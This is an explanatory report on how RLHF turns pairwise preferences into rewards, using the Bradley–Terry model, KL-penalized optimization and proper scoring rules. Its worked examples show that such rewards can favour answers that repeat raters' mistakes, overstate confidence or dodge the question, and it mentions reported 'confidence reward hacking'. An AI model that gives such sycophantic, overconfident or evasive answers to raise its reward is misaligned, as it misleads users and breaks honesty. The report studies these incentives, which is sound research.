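# Why rewards built from pairwise preferences do not reliably pay for truthful answers

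## How comparisons between answers become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict what people would pick, then trains the language model to score well on those predictions. With this method, nobody has to write down what a good answer is. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. But people also ask language models questions that do have a right answer, and developers often use the same kind of reward for these too. Nothing in the method guarantees that a model maximizing this reward will tell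 people what it believes.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human preferences to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one they liked better, taking three to five seconds per choice. About an hour of this was enough to teach a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI did the same with text, training the language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Later that year, OpenAI used nearly the same procedure to produce ChatGPT, as Lambert recounts in his textbook, the RLHF Book.

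### From a rater's choice to a score

The correct answer to the question "Do people use only ten percent of their brains?" is no; the ten percent figure is a popular myth. Suppose the answering model (the language model being trained) is 95 percent sure of this, but many of the raters (the people who compare its answers) believe the myth.

The developer starts from a model that can already follow instructions, usually because it was trained to imitate answers written by people. The model picks its words partly at random, so asking it the same question twice yields two different answers. Asked whether people use only a tenth of their brains, it might answer "No. Scans show activity throughout the brain, and damage to almost any part of it has effects" the first time and "Yes, most of us use about a tenth, and the rest is untapped potential" the second. A rater sees the question and both answers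 and picks one. The dataset includes the question, the two answers and the pick, but not the rater's reasons or anything she knew or looked up.

Developers collect comparisons through different interfaces. For early versions of its model Claude, Anthropic had raters place each pair of answers on an eight-point scale that did not allow ties, though other interfaces do. Lambert reports that in practice almost everyone reduces the result to a chosen and a rejected answer. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers at a time, which is faster than comparing pairs separately because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. They collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts (the text a user sends).

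The reward model comes next. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. To tie scores to choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives it in two lines. Give each answer a positive strength p, and let the chance that A beats B be A's share of the total, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Then write each strength as the exponential of a score, since a neural network naturally puts out numbers of either sign, and the share becomes

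$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))}$$

This chance is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings likewise predicts who wins.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the choices in the dataset look as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

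$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})))}$$

and the developer minimizes its average over all pairs. When the chosen answer already leads by 2, the loss is about 0.13; when it trails by 2, the loss is about 2.13. So the fitting pushes hardest on pairs where the reward model predicted the wrong winner. If 60 out of 100 raters pick "yes" on the brain question, the loss is lowest when "yes" leads by log(60/40), or about 0.41, a number that summarizes how these raters split.

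Both formulas use only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes neither the predicted chances nor the loss, so the data cannot determine the overall level. Developers set it by convention. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. Since raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, the scores for each prompt could even be shifted by a different amount and still fit the comparisons equally well. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt, and a score of 3 does not by itself show that an answer is good or true. The data do determine the size of the gap between two scores, because it depends on how often raters choose one answer over the other.

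The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption about how people choose, and Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature." *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of conditions under which it holds: every answer has a fixed underlying value, each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's value and picks the answer with the higher total, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted the formula to include a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that people still make mistakes even when one option is far better.

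Sun and colleagues also point out that an answer in a reward-modelling dataset is typically compared with only one other answer, once, whereas a language model on a public leaderboard may be compared with others tens of thousands of times. The reward model has to estimate a new answer's score from the textual features it shares with answers in the data. How well that works depends partly on how consistent the raters are. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, raters agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72 percent accuracy, and those of new raters with 70 percent accuracy.

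### From a score to a trained model

Once the reward model is trained, the developer no longer needs a rater for each answer. The answering model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the answering model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over many thousands of prompts.

Maximizing the score alone would be risky, because the reward model is only an approximation and is least reliable on answers unlike those in its data. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for a prompt x as

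$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here π is the answering model, seen as a set of probabilities over possible answers y, and π_start is the same model before this stage of training. The first term is the average score of π's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have drifted from the old ones, and is zero when they are identical. The number β is the optimization pressure, which sets the relative weight of the two terms. A larger β weakens the penalty for drift, so training pushes harder towards high scores. Shapira and colleagues also use a form in which a larger β means more pressure, but Ouyang and colleagues multiply the penalty by β, so in their formula a larger β means less.

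If the answering model could take on any set of probabilities at all, the objective would have an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Actual training algorithms only approximate this, but the formula makes the effect of β easy to compute. Suppose the brain question has just two answers, the starting model says "no" 95 times out of 100, and "yes" leads by the 0.41 from before. The share of "yes" rises from 5 percent to 7 percent at β = 1, 29 percent at β = 5, and 75 percent at β = 10. For simplicity, this example assumes that the model's confidence in an answer equals how often it gives that answer, which need not be true. Its confidence affects the result only through how often it said "no" before training, and a large enough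 β outweighs that.

A developer can also use the reward model without further training through best-of-N selection, which samples N answers to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. A larger N has much the same effect as a larger β, because the returned answer then tends to have a higher score.

Direct preference optimization, which dates from 2023, trains the answering model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. According to the RLHF Book, it solves the same optimization problem with fewer components, so the model still learns whatever the comparisons favour.

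### AI judges, and rewards that a program checks

Human raters are slow and expensive, so a developer can instead use an AI judge, which is a language model that compares or scores answers. The prompt that Lambert reproduces instructs the model to act as an impartial judge of two assistants' answers, explain its reasoning and finish with a verdict for A, for B or for a tie. The verdict replaces the rater's pick in the dataset, and the developer fits the reward model with the same formula and loss. Alternatively, the developer can skip the fitting and use the judge's verdicts or scores directly as the reward. Lambert notes that AI judges are cheaper to set up than trained reward models, though they tend to do worse on tests of reward models and have blind spots of their own. In this report, an evaluator is either a rater or an AI judge, and a preference reward is any reward derived from evaluators'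 choices between answers.

For some tasks a developer needs no evaluator, because a program can check the result by comparing the final number with an answer key or running the code against a set of tests. Such rewards have become the norm in a large part of the field since the autumn of 2024. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) calls them the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning, and associates learned preference rewards with open-ended prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends making a task checkable by program whenever possible, partly because training can exploit flaws in a learned reward model. But it acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. The rule can be hard to write even in mathematics, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives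 the correctness of a proof as an example.

So current developers use both program-checked rewards and human preference feedback. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model trained with both. Its developers trained specialist versions for areas including mathematics, code, tool use and human preference, then merged them into a single general model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a hybrid of the two kinds of reward. The developer lists explicit criteria for quality, an AI judge assesses each one, and a formula combines the results into one number, so the reward is only as good as the judge.

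The brain question has a settled answer, so a program with an answer key could check a bare "yes" or "no". But a chatbot answers it with a paragraph containing an explanation, some supporting claims and a degree of confidence, and no simple program can grade all of that. Evaluators therefore tend to judge the answers to factual questions in ordinary conversation, even though the facts are not a matter of preference.

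### Truthful answers and honest answers

A truthful answer matches the facts, while an honest answer matches what the model believes. On the brain question, a plain "no" is both if the model believes it. A model that was 95 percent sure of the myth would be honest but wrong if it said "yes". If it said "no" because raters seemed to like that answer, it would be dishonest, and truthful only by accident. A model that is 95 percent sure the answer is "no" and says "there is no doubt whatever" has the facts right but overstates its belief.

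Ouyang and colleagues drew this distinction in 2022 but measured only truthfulness, because they saw no way to read a model's beliefs and compare them with its output. They found that training on preferences can go along with more truthful answers. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark that includes questions chosen because GPT-3 did badly on them, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarizing a given text, it made up information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But in those tasks the source text is in the prompt, so a careful rater could catch inventions by checking it. The summarizing result is weaker evidence about questions where the rater has to rely on memory. The instructions mattered too. Contractors were told to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first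 only in the final evaluation.

The distinction also limits what we can expect of a reward, which cannot make a model report a fact it has no inkling of. A reward can encourage the model to report what it believes or discourage it from doing so. If the model does report its beliefs, its answers will be about as truthful as those beliefs are accurate.

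## What incentive compatibility requires of a reward for answers

Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible when participants do best by truthfully reporting what only they know or, in the words of Nobel Prize Outreach's *Mechanism design theory*, when it is best for them "to put their cards on the table". Andrä and Broll, in *The Nobel Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, credit Leonid Hurwicz with introducing the notion in 1972. It belongs to mechanism design, the study of rules for auctions and other procedures in which participants hold private information. In preference training, the reward is the rule, and the private information is what the answering model believes about the question.

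### The test

Suppose a user asks whether a museum opens on Mondays. The answering model doesn't know, but it believes with probability p that the answer is yes. It reports a probability q, which may or may not equal p. The reward is R(q, 1) if the museum does open on Mondays and R(q, 0) if it doesn't, so the model's expected reward for reporting q is

$$p\,R(q,1) + (1-p)\,R(q,0)$$

The reward is incentive-compatible if, for every p from 0 to 1, reporting q = p gives a higher expected reward than any other report. A proper scoring rule is a rule with this property that computes the reward from the stated probability and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such a rule "strictly proper" and use "proper" more loosely, to include rules under which other reports may tie with the honest one. The strict definition is the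 useful one here, because a reward that is the same for every report meets the looser definition but gives no reason to be honest.

The condition has to hold for every p because a reward that was always highest for "70 percent" would suit only a model that believed 70 percent. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, point out that the probability in this calculation is subjective, and that calling it the true probability of the event is misleading. The test is therefore whether the reward favors honest answers, which can still be untrue if the model's belief is wrong.

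### One rule that passes and one that fails

Weather services met this problem long before anyone trained a language model. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that grading schemes could lead a forecaster to "hedging" or "playing the system", meaning that he forecast something other than what he thought would happen. For forecasts stated as probabilities, Brier proposed grading by the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. Turned into a reward for a yes-or-no question, with the outcome equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, his rule is

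$$R = 1 - (q - \text{outcome})^2$$

To see that it passes, take the expected reward and collect the terms in q:

$$1 - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 \;=\; 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

The report q appears only in the last term, which subtracts the squared distance between q and the belief p. This term is zero when q = p and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so only the honest report maximizes it, whatever p is. A model that assigns probability 0.7 to "yes" has an expected reward of 0.79 if it reports 0.7, and 0.70 if it reports 1.

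A simpler rule would subtract the plain distance, R = 1 − |q − outcome|. This pays exactly the probability that the model gave to what turned out to be true, which sounds fair. But the expected reward is now

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) \;=\; (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q$$

and this is a straight line in q. Whenever p is above one half the line rises all the way to q = 1, so the model does best by claiming certainty. Below one half it does best by reporting 0. Jolliffe and Stephenson use this linear rule as their example of a score that always rewards hedging to 0 or 1, and Gneiting and Raftery call it improper "despite its intuitive appeal."

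| Report, when the belief is 0.7 | Expected reward, quadratic rule | Expected reward, linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The two columns differ by q(1 − q) in every row. The quadratic rule is therefore the linear rule plus a bonus for expressing uncertainty, which is largest at q = 0.5 and zero when q is 0 or 1. The model receives this bonus whether or not the museum is open. Without it, the model would get a higher expected reward by exaggerating its confidence.

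The quadratic rule's penalty is also small near the honest report. Saying 0.75 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by only 0.0025. Even a slight extra reward for confidence changes the best report. For example, adding a bonus of 0.2 times q shifts it from 0.7 to 0.8. Adding an amount that depends only on the fact doesn't change the best report, because the model can't influence that amount.

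### Why the reward has to depend on the fact

Now suppose the reward for each report q is the same, R(q), whether or not the museum opens on Mondays. The expected reward is pR(q) + (1 − p)R(q) = R(q), which does not depend on the belief p. A model nearly sure of "yes" and one nearly sure of "no" therefore have the same best report (or the same several, if some tie), so honesty cannot be uniquely best for both.

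Every possible rule can be drawn as a set of straight lines, one for each report. The line for a report q shows its expected reward at each belief p, running from R(q, 0) at p = 0 to R(q, 1) at p = 1. A reward-maximizing model gives the report whose line is highest at its own p. For the reward to be incentive compatible, the line for "70 percent" must be above all the others at p = 0.7, the line for "71 percent" at p = 0.71, and so on. The upper edge of all these lines must therefore be a curve that keeps bending upwards.

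McCarthy characterized proper rules for a finite number of outcomes in 1956, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed the theory in 1971 as a foundation for subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery give Savage's representation in rigorous form. For a yes-or-no question, each strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex curve G, where G(p) is the expected reward of an honest model with belief p, and

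$$R(p,1) - R(p,0) = G'(p)$$

The left side is how much more reward the model gets if the answer turns out to be yes rather than no. This difference has to equal the slope of the curve, which increases with p. Under the quadratic rule, it is 2p − 1. If the reward doesn't depend on the true answer, the difference is zero for every report, so all the lines are flat and the same line is highest everywhere.

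A reward for truthful answers must depend on the fact, but that is not enough. The linear rule's expected-reward lines have the same slopes as the quadratic rule's, but they all cross at p = 0.5. At every other p, the highest line is one of the two steepest, which are for reports of 0 and 1.

In preference training the reward comes from evaluators' choices, so it can depend on the truth only if those choices do. The raters who picked "yes" on the brain question 60 times out of 100 believed a myth, and presumably would have split the same way if the myth had been true. Their choices would then give "yes" the same lead of 0.41 in either case. The key question about any preference reward is therefore whether evaluators can tell a true answer from a false one.

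### Plain answers and stated confidence

A model often answers "yes" or "no" without giving a probability. Let p be the model's probability that "yes" is correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the expected reward is p for "yes" and 1 − p for "no", so "yes" has the higher expected reward exactly when p is above one half. This reward therefore favors the answer the model believes is more likely, which is all that a one-word answer can express about its belief. Gneiting and Raftery list the corresponding rule for probabilities, the zero-one score, as proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.6 and 0.99 earn the same score when the event happens.

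The sizes of the rewards also matter. Suppose visitors like to hear that a museum is open, so the reward is 2 for a correct "yes", 1 for a correct "no" and 0 for a wrong answer. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.4 has an expected reward of 0.8 for saying "yes" and 0.6 for saying "no". It therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer that it rates as probably false, even though only correct answers are rewarded. For the best answer to switch from "no" to "yes" at a probability of one half, the reward for a correct answer must exceed the reward for a wrong one by the same amount whether the truth is "yes" or "no".

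Allowing "I don't know" as an answer creates another problem. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with even a small chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of the program-checked rewards now common in training for mathematics, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) repeats it. Even when the program checks answers perfectly against a key, such a reward gives a model no reason to admit that it is unsure.

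Damani and colleagues had the model give an answer and a confidence q that the answer is right, and added a Brier term to the reward:

$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0. It isn't obvious that this is safe, because a model could pick an answer that it knows is wrong, state zero confidence and collect a perfect score on the second term. They prove that this doesn't pay. For an answer with probability p of being right, the best confidence is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². The deliberately wrong answer earns 0, and the likeliest answer earns the most.

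Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier term. The logarithmic rule penalizes an answer by −log of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Under this rule, an honest answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence receives 0, so it is the better choice. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the logarithmic penalty having no upper limit.

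They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. Accuracy was nearly the same after training on correctness alone (63.0 percent) and after training with the Brier term (62.1 percent). But the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, was 0.37 with correctness alone and 0.03 with the Brier term. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone, and 0.21 after training with the Brier term.

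The comparison is a little unfair to the correctness-only model, since it wasn't trained to state a confidence and the researchers prompted it for one afterwards. Still, a reward that doesn't depend on the stated confidence gives the model no incentive to make that confidence accurate, so the result is what we would expect from the theory.

The same thing can happen when nobody asks the model for a confidence and the probabilities are those it uses to pick among options. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model for choosing among fixed options, notes that a 1-or-0 reward is largest on average when the model puts all its probability on one option, so it "trains the answer, not the probability." *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise predicts overconfidence from such a reward. Both discuss a fix that subtracts the probability the model gave to the option it picked from the 1-or-0 reward for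 correctness. On average, this produces the training updates that would reduce half the Brier score.

### Honest raters and accurate rewards

Most work on incentive compatibility in preference training is about whether a rater gains by reporting preferences other than her own. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider raters who want the trained model to suit their own tastes and may misreport. They show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences give such raters a reason to misreport. In the worst case, a single rater can ruin the result for everyone by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. With k raters, any method that leaves no gain from misreporting can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction.

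Other researchers propose paying raters for good reports. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) design payments for settings such as households that offer to shift their electricity use. They prove that the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. They call feedback truthful when a participant's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with her own costs and payments included. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan also account for effort, because a rater can click without reading. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) connects this work to older schemes such as the Bayesian truth serum, which pay people for sincere opinions when nobody can observe the right answer.

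Even if raters report their preferences faithfully, the answering model can still have a reason to lie. A rater who believes the brain myth and picks "yes" is reporting her preference honestly, but the reward built from her choices is higher for "yes", so a model that is 95 percent sure of "no" gets less reward for saying so. Conversely, a rater can improve the reward by misreporting her preference. She might privately enjoy the myth but pick "no" because the developer pays her for matching an answer key.

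A reward can be accurate on average and still not be incentive compatible, because incentive compatibility requires it to favour the true answer on each question. Suppose evaluators favour the true answer on 90 questions out of 100. A model that knows all 100 answers, and also knows which ten the evaluators get wrong, is preferred 90 times if it always answers truthfully and 100 times if it repeats the evaluators' mistakes on those ten.

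A score can rank honest forecasters correctly and still reward each of them for exaggerating. Under the linear rule, an honest forecaster with well-founded beliefs of 0.9 averages 0.82, and a less informed one with well-founded beliefs of 0.7 averages 0.58. The ranking is correct, but both would have scored higher by claiming certainty. Meteorologists found a subtler case in skill scores, which compare a forecaster's score with that of a reference forecast, such as the usual frequency of rain, because some places and seasons are easier to predict than others. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. According to Jolliffe and Stephenson, the Brier skill score remains proper if the reference comes from other data, but not if it is the frequency of rain in the sample being assessed, though the gain from hedging shrinks as the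 sample grows.

### A trained model need not maximize its reward

The test is which report would earn the most, but one can fairly object that training doesn't produce a model that works this out and acts on it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a trained system's habits without becoming what the system values. He calls a system a reward optimizer only if it would reliably choose, for example, getting reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without getting reward. He later added that the argument is about training algorithms such as PPO, which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT.

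The repaired reward in *Narrow Decision Models* gives an example where training does not lead to the highest average reward. In this example, a model picks "yes" with some probability on questions where "yes" is right 70 percent of the time. Its reward is 1 for a correct pick or 0 for an incorrect one, minus the probability it gave to that pick. The average reward is highest, at 0.02, when the model picks "yes" 60 percent of the time, which is miscalibrated. But training settles at the calibrated 70 percent, where the average reward is zero, because the algorithm treats the subtracted probability as a fixed number when it computes each update.

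That gap exists because the reward contains the model's own probability of picking the option. When the reward depends only on the answer and the fact, the average update of such an algorithm raises the expected reward, leaving aside the penalty for drift. If a model sometimes says "certainly" and sometimes "probably" on questions of the same kind, and "certainly" gets a higher reward, training makes it say "certainly" more often, even if the model has no intention of raising its reward.

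The algorithm also doesn't need access to the model's beliefs. Brier showed that a forecaster who must give the same forecast every time scores best by stating how often the event occurs. In his sample it rained on 3 days out of 10, and a constant forecast of 30 percent gave a penalty of 0.42, against 0.44 for a constant 20 percent and 0.60 for always forecasting no rain. A model that can't tell a group of questions apart is in the same position, and a proper scoring rule pushes its stated confidence towards the share it gets right.

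If a reward fails the test of incentive compatibility, training favours a dishonest report for some beliefs, but this doesn't show that a particular model lies or intends to. The penalty for drift may keep the model close to its starting point, or the answer with the higher reward may never come up during training and so never be reinforced. InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, although its reward was built from preferences. A model that does learn to repeat a myth might still believe the opposite, or its beliefs might change along with its answers, and we can't tell which from the reward alone.

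A reward that passes the test doesn't guarantee an honest model either. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with the Brier term still had a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of these functions, in which the reward for a correct answer can also vary with the stated confidence. It reports "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets.

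## What a Bradley–Terry reward measures

To see what a reward fitted to comparisons measures, suppose a developer has unlimited comparisons between two answers, A and B, and that raters pick A with probability P. A reward model that gives A a lead of d predicts that A wins with probability σ(d), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The average loss is then

$$-P\log\sigma(d)\;-\;(1-P)\log(1-\sigma(d))$$

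The slope of this loss with respect to d is σ(d) − P. While the predicted chance is below P, raising d lowers the loss, and once it is above P, raising d increases the loss. The minimum is where σ(d) = P, and solving for d gives

$$r(A)-r(B)=\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds that a rater picks A over B. With three or more answers, the same equation holds for every pair if one set of scores can match all the choice probabilities. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the best fit then reproduces the probability for every pair that appears in the data. Sun and colleagues show that when a neural network estimates the scores from features of the text, its predicted probabilities approach the real ones as comparisons accumulate, provided the true scores vary smoothly enough with those features.

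Even with ample data and a correct model, the gap between two answers' scores measures how raters choose between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the score as representing whatever aspects of an answer the rater is using. The equation has no term for truth, so being true can raise an answer's score only by making raters pick it more often. A pleasant tone, or agreement with what the rater already thinks, can raise the score in the same way.

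### The brain question with numbers

Here is the brain question again, with invented numbers. Suppose 30 percent of raters know that people use far more than a tenth of their brains, and 70 percent believe the myth. Each rater picks the answer that matches her belief 90 percent of the time. The true answer, "no", then wins

$$0.3\times 0.9+0.7\times 0.1=0.34$$

or 34 percent of comparisons. Its lead is log(0.34/0.66) = −0.66, so the reward model scores it 0.66 lower than the myth.

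More generally, let k be the share of raters who know the fact and a the chance that a rater picks the answer she believes. The true answer's share of wins differs from one half by

$$P-\tfrac12 = 2\,(k-\tfrac12)(a-\tfrac12)$$

As long as raters follow their beliefs more often than not, the true answer gets the higher score when more than 50 percent of raters are informed and the lower score when fewer than 50 percent are.

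| Raters who know the fact | Comparisons the true answer wins | Lead of the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | −2.20 |
| 30% | 34% | −0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 66% | +0.66 |
| 100% | 90% | +2.20 |

The gap in reward between a true answer and a false one measures how widely raters know the fact, not how well established it is. A well-documented but obscure fact can score lower than a popular error, while a truism scores far above a false alternative.

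If the answering model again starts out saying "no" 95 times out of 100, a lead of 0.66 for the myth raises the share of "yes" answers to 98 percent at an optimization pressure of β = 10. The earlier lead of 0.41 raises it to 75 percent at the same pressure.

### Pooling raters who know different things

A reward model doesn't take the rater's identity as input, so it gives an answer a single score even when informed and misinformed raters would judge it differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the standard model assumes all raters have the same preferences, although they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

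*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Its examples include the rater's identity and circumstances that she can observe but the model can't. Her knowledge of brains and anything she looked up before choosing also fit the description.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to pairwise preferences provably ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that raters prefer an answer to the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of answers, a reward model that can give each answer any score, and a small penalty on large scores to ensure a single best fit. It does not require raters' choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

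In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that a Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by their win rates. At the best fit, slightly changing one answer's score can't reduce the loss, so the answer's average predicted chance of winning must equal its actual win rate. Since the predicted chance rises with the score, the answer with the higher win rate must have the higher score. Ernst Zermelo found this equality before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, though they all assumed that choices followed the model.

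A win rate counts every pick equally, however much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but a few need the information badly. The fitted reward is higher for answers that leave it out, although including it would do more good on average. Picks also count equally whatever the rater knows, so a rater who has read the neuroscience has no more influence than one who half remembers an advertisement.

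When raters disagree about the facts, the answer with the highest win rate may be one that avoids the question. Suppose the answering model can also give an evasive answer, "Scientists still have a lot to learn about how we use our brains." In another invented group, 40 percent of raters know the fact and rank the answers true, evasive, false. Another 40 percent believe the myth and rank them false, evasive, true. The remaining 20 percent are unsure, so they put the evasive answer first and split evenly on which of the other two comes second. The table shows how often each answer beats the others.

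| | Against true | Against evasive | Against false | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | – | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Evasive | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| False | 50% | 40% | – | 45% |

The evasive answer is the first choice of only 20 percent of raters, yet it has the highest win rate, 60 percent. Everyone who believes the myth prefers it to the true answer, and everyone who knows better prefers it to the false answer. These percentages fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the evasive answer scoring log(60/40), or 0.41, higher than each of the others. Its lead therefore isn't caused by poor model fit. Averaging doesn't cause it either, since the evasive answer also beats each rival by majority vote.

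Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of the Borda count, which favours compromises that no group strongly objects to and ranks polarizing answers lower. That may be a reasonable way to choose a tone of voice, but on a factual question, one of the two polarizing answers is correct. A model that assigns a 95 percent probability to one of them gets a higher reward for not stating it.

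### When the score depends on the rejected answers

Often no set of scores matches all the choice probabilities. Suppose 55 percent of raters know the fact and again rank the answers true, evasive, false. The other 45 percent are unsure but lean towards the myth, and rank them evasive, false, true. The true answer then beats each rival in 55 percent of comparisons, so it would score higher than the false answer if the dataset contained only those two.

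When the data include all three answers and every pair is equally common, the evasive answer gets the highest score. It wins 45 percent of its comparisons with the true answer and all of its comparisons with the false one, so its overall win rate is 72.5 percent, compared with 55 percent for the true answer. The best-fitting scores put it 0.53 ahead of the true answer, which implies that it wins 63 percent of their direct comparisons rather than the actual 45 percent.

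The evasive answer scores high because it beats the myth so easily, so its score depends on how often the myth appears in the data. When the developer draws both answers in each pair from the same source, the evasive answer outscores the true one if false answers make up more than 10 percent of that source. If they make up less, the true answer scores higher, even though the raters and their opinions are the same.

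Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that, in general, if the Bradley–Terry model can't capture the choices perfectly, the best-fitting reward depends on which answers the developer sampled for comparison. The fit matches each answer's average win rate against the sampled answers, and that average changes with the mixture of answers sampled. When the model does capture the choices, the scores match the win rate for every pair separately, so changing how often each answer appears has no effect.

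The answers being compared usually come from the answering model, so their mixture changes during training. Munos and colleagues point out that a developer who collects new comparisons after each round of training therefore has to refit the reward model. In the example, refitting could help if the answering model seldom repeats the myth, because the true answer would then score highest. It could also hurt if training on the first reward model has already made the answering model evasive, because the true answer may then appear too rarely for the developer to estimate its score well.

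Paraphrases matter for the same reason. The true answers to the brain question score higher than the evasive ones when one of twenty sampled answers states the myth, but lower when three state it in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. But a developer using it has to define when two answers count as close, and "people use ten percent" and "people don't use only ten percent" contradict each other despite differing by very few words.

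Pooled choices can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. If three equal groups of raters rank the answers, from best to worst, as true-evasive-false, evasive-false-true, and false-true-evasive, then two thirds prefer the true answer to the evasive one, two thirds prefer the evasive answer to the false one, and two thirds prefer the false answer to the true one. No set of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score.

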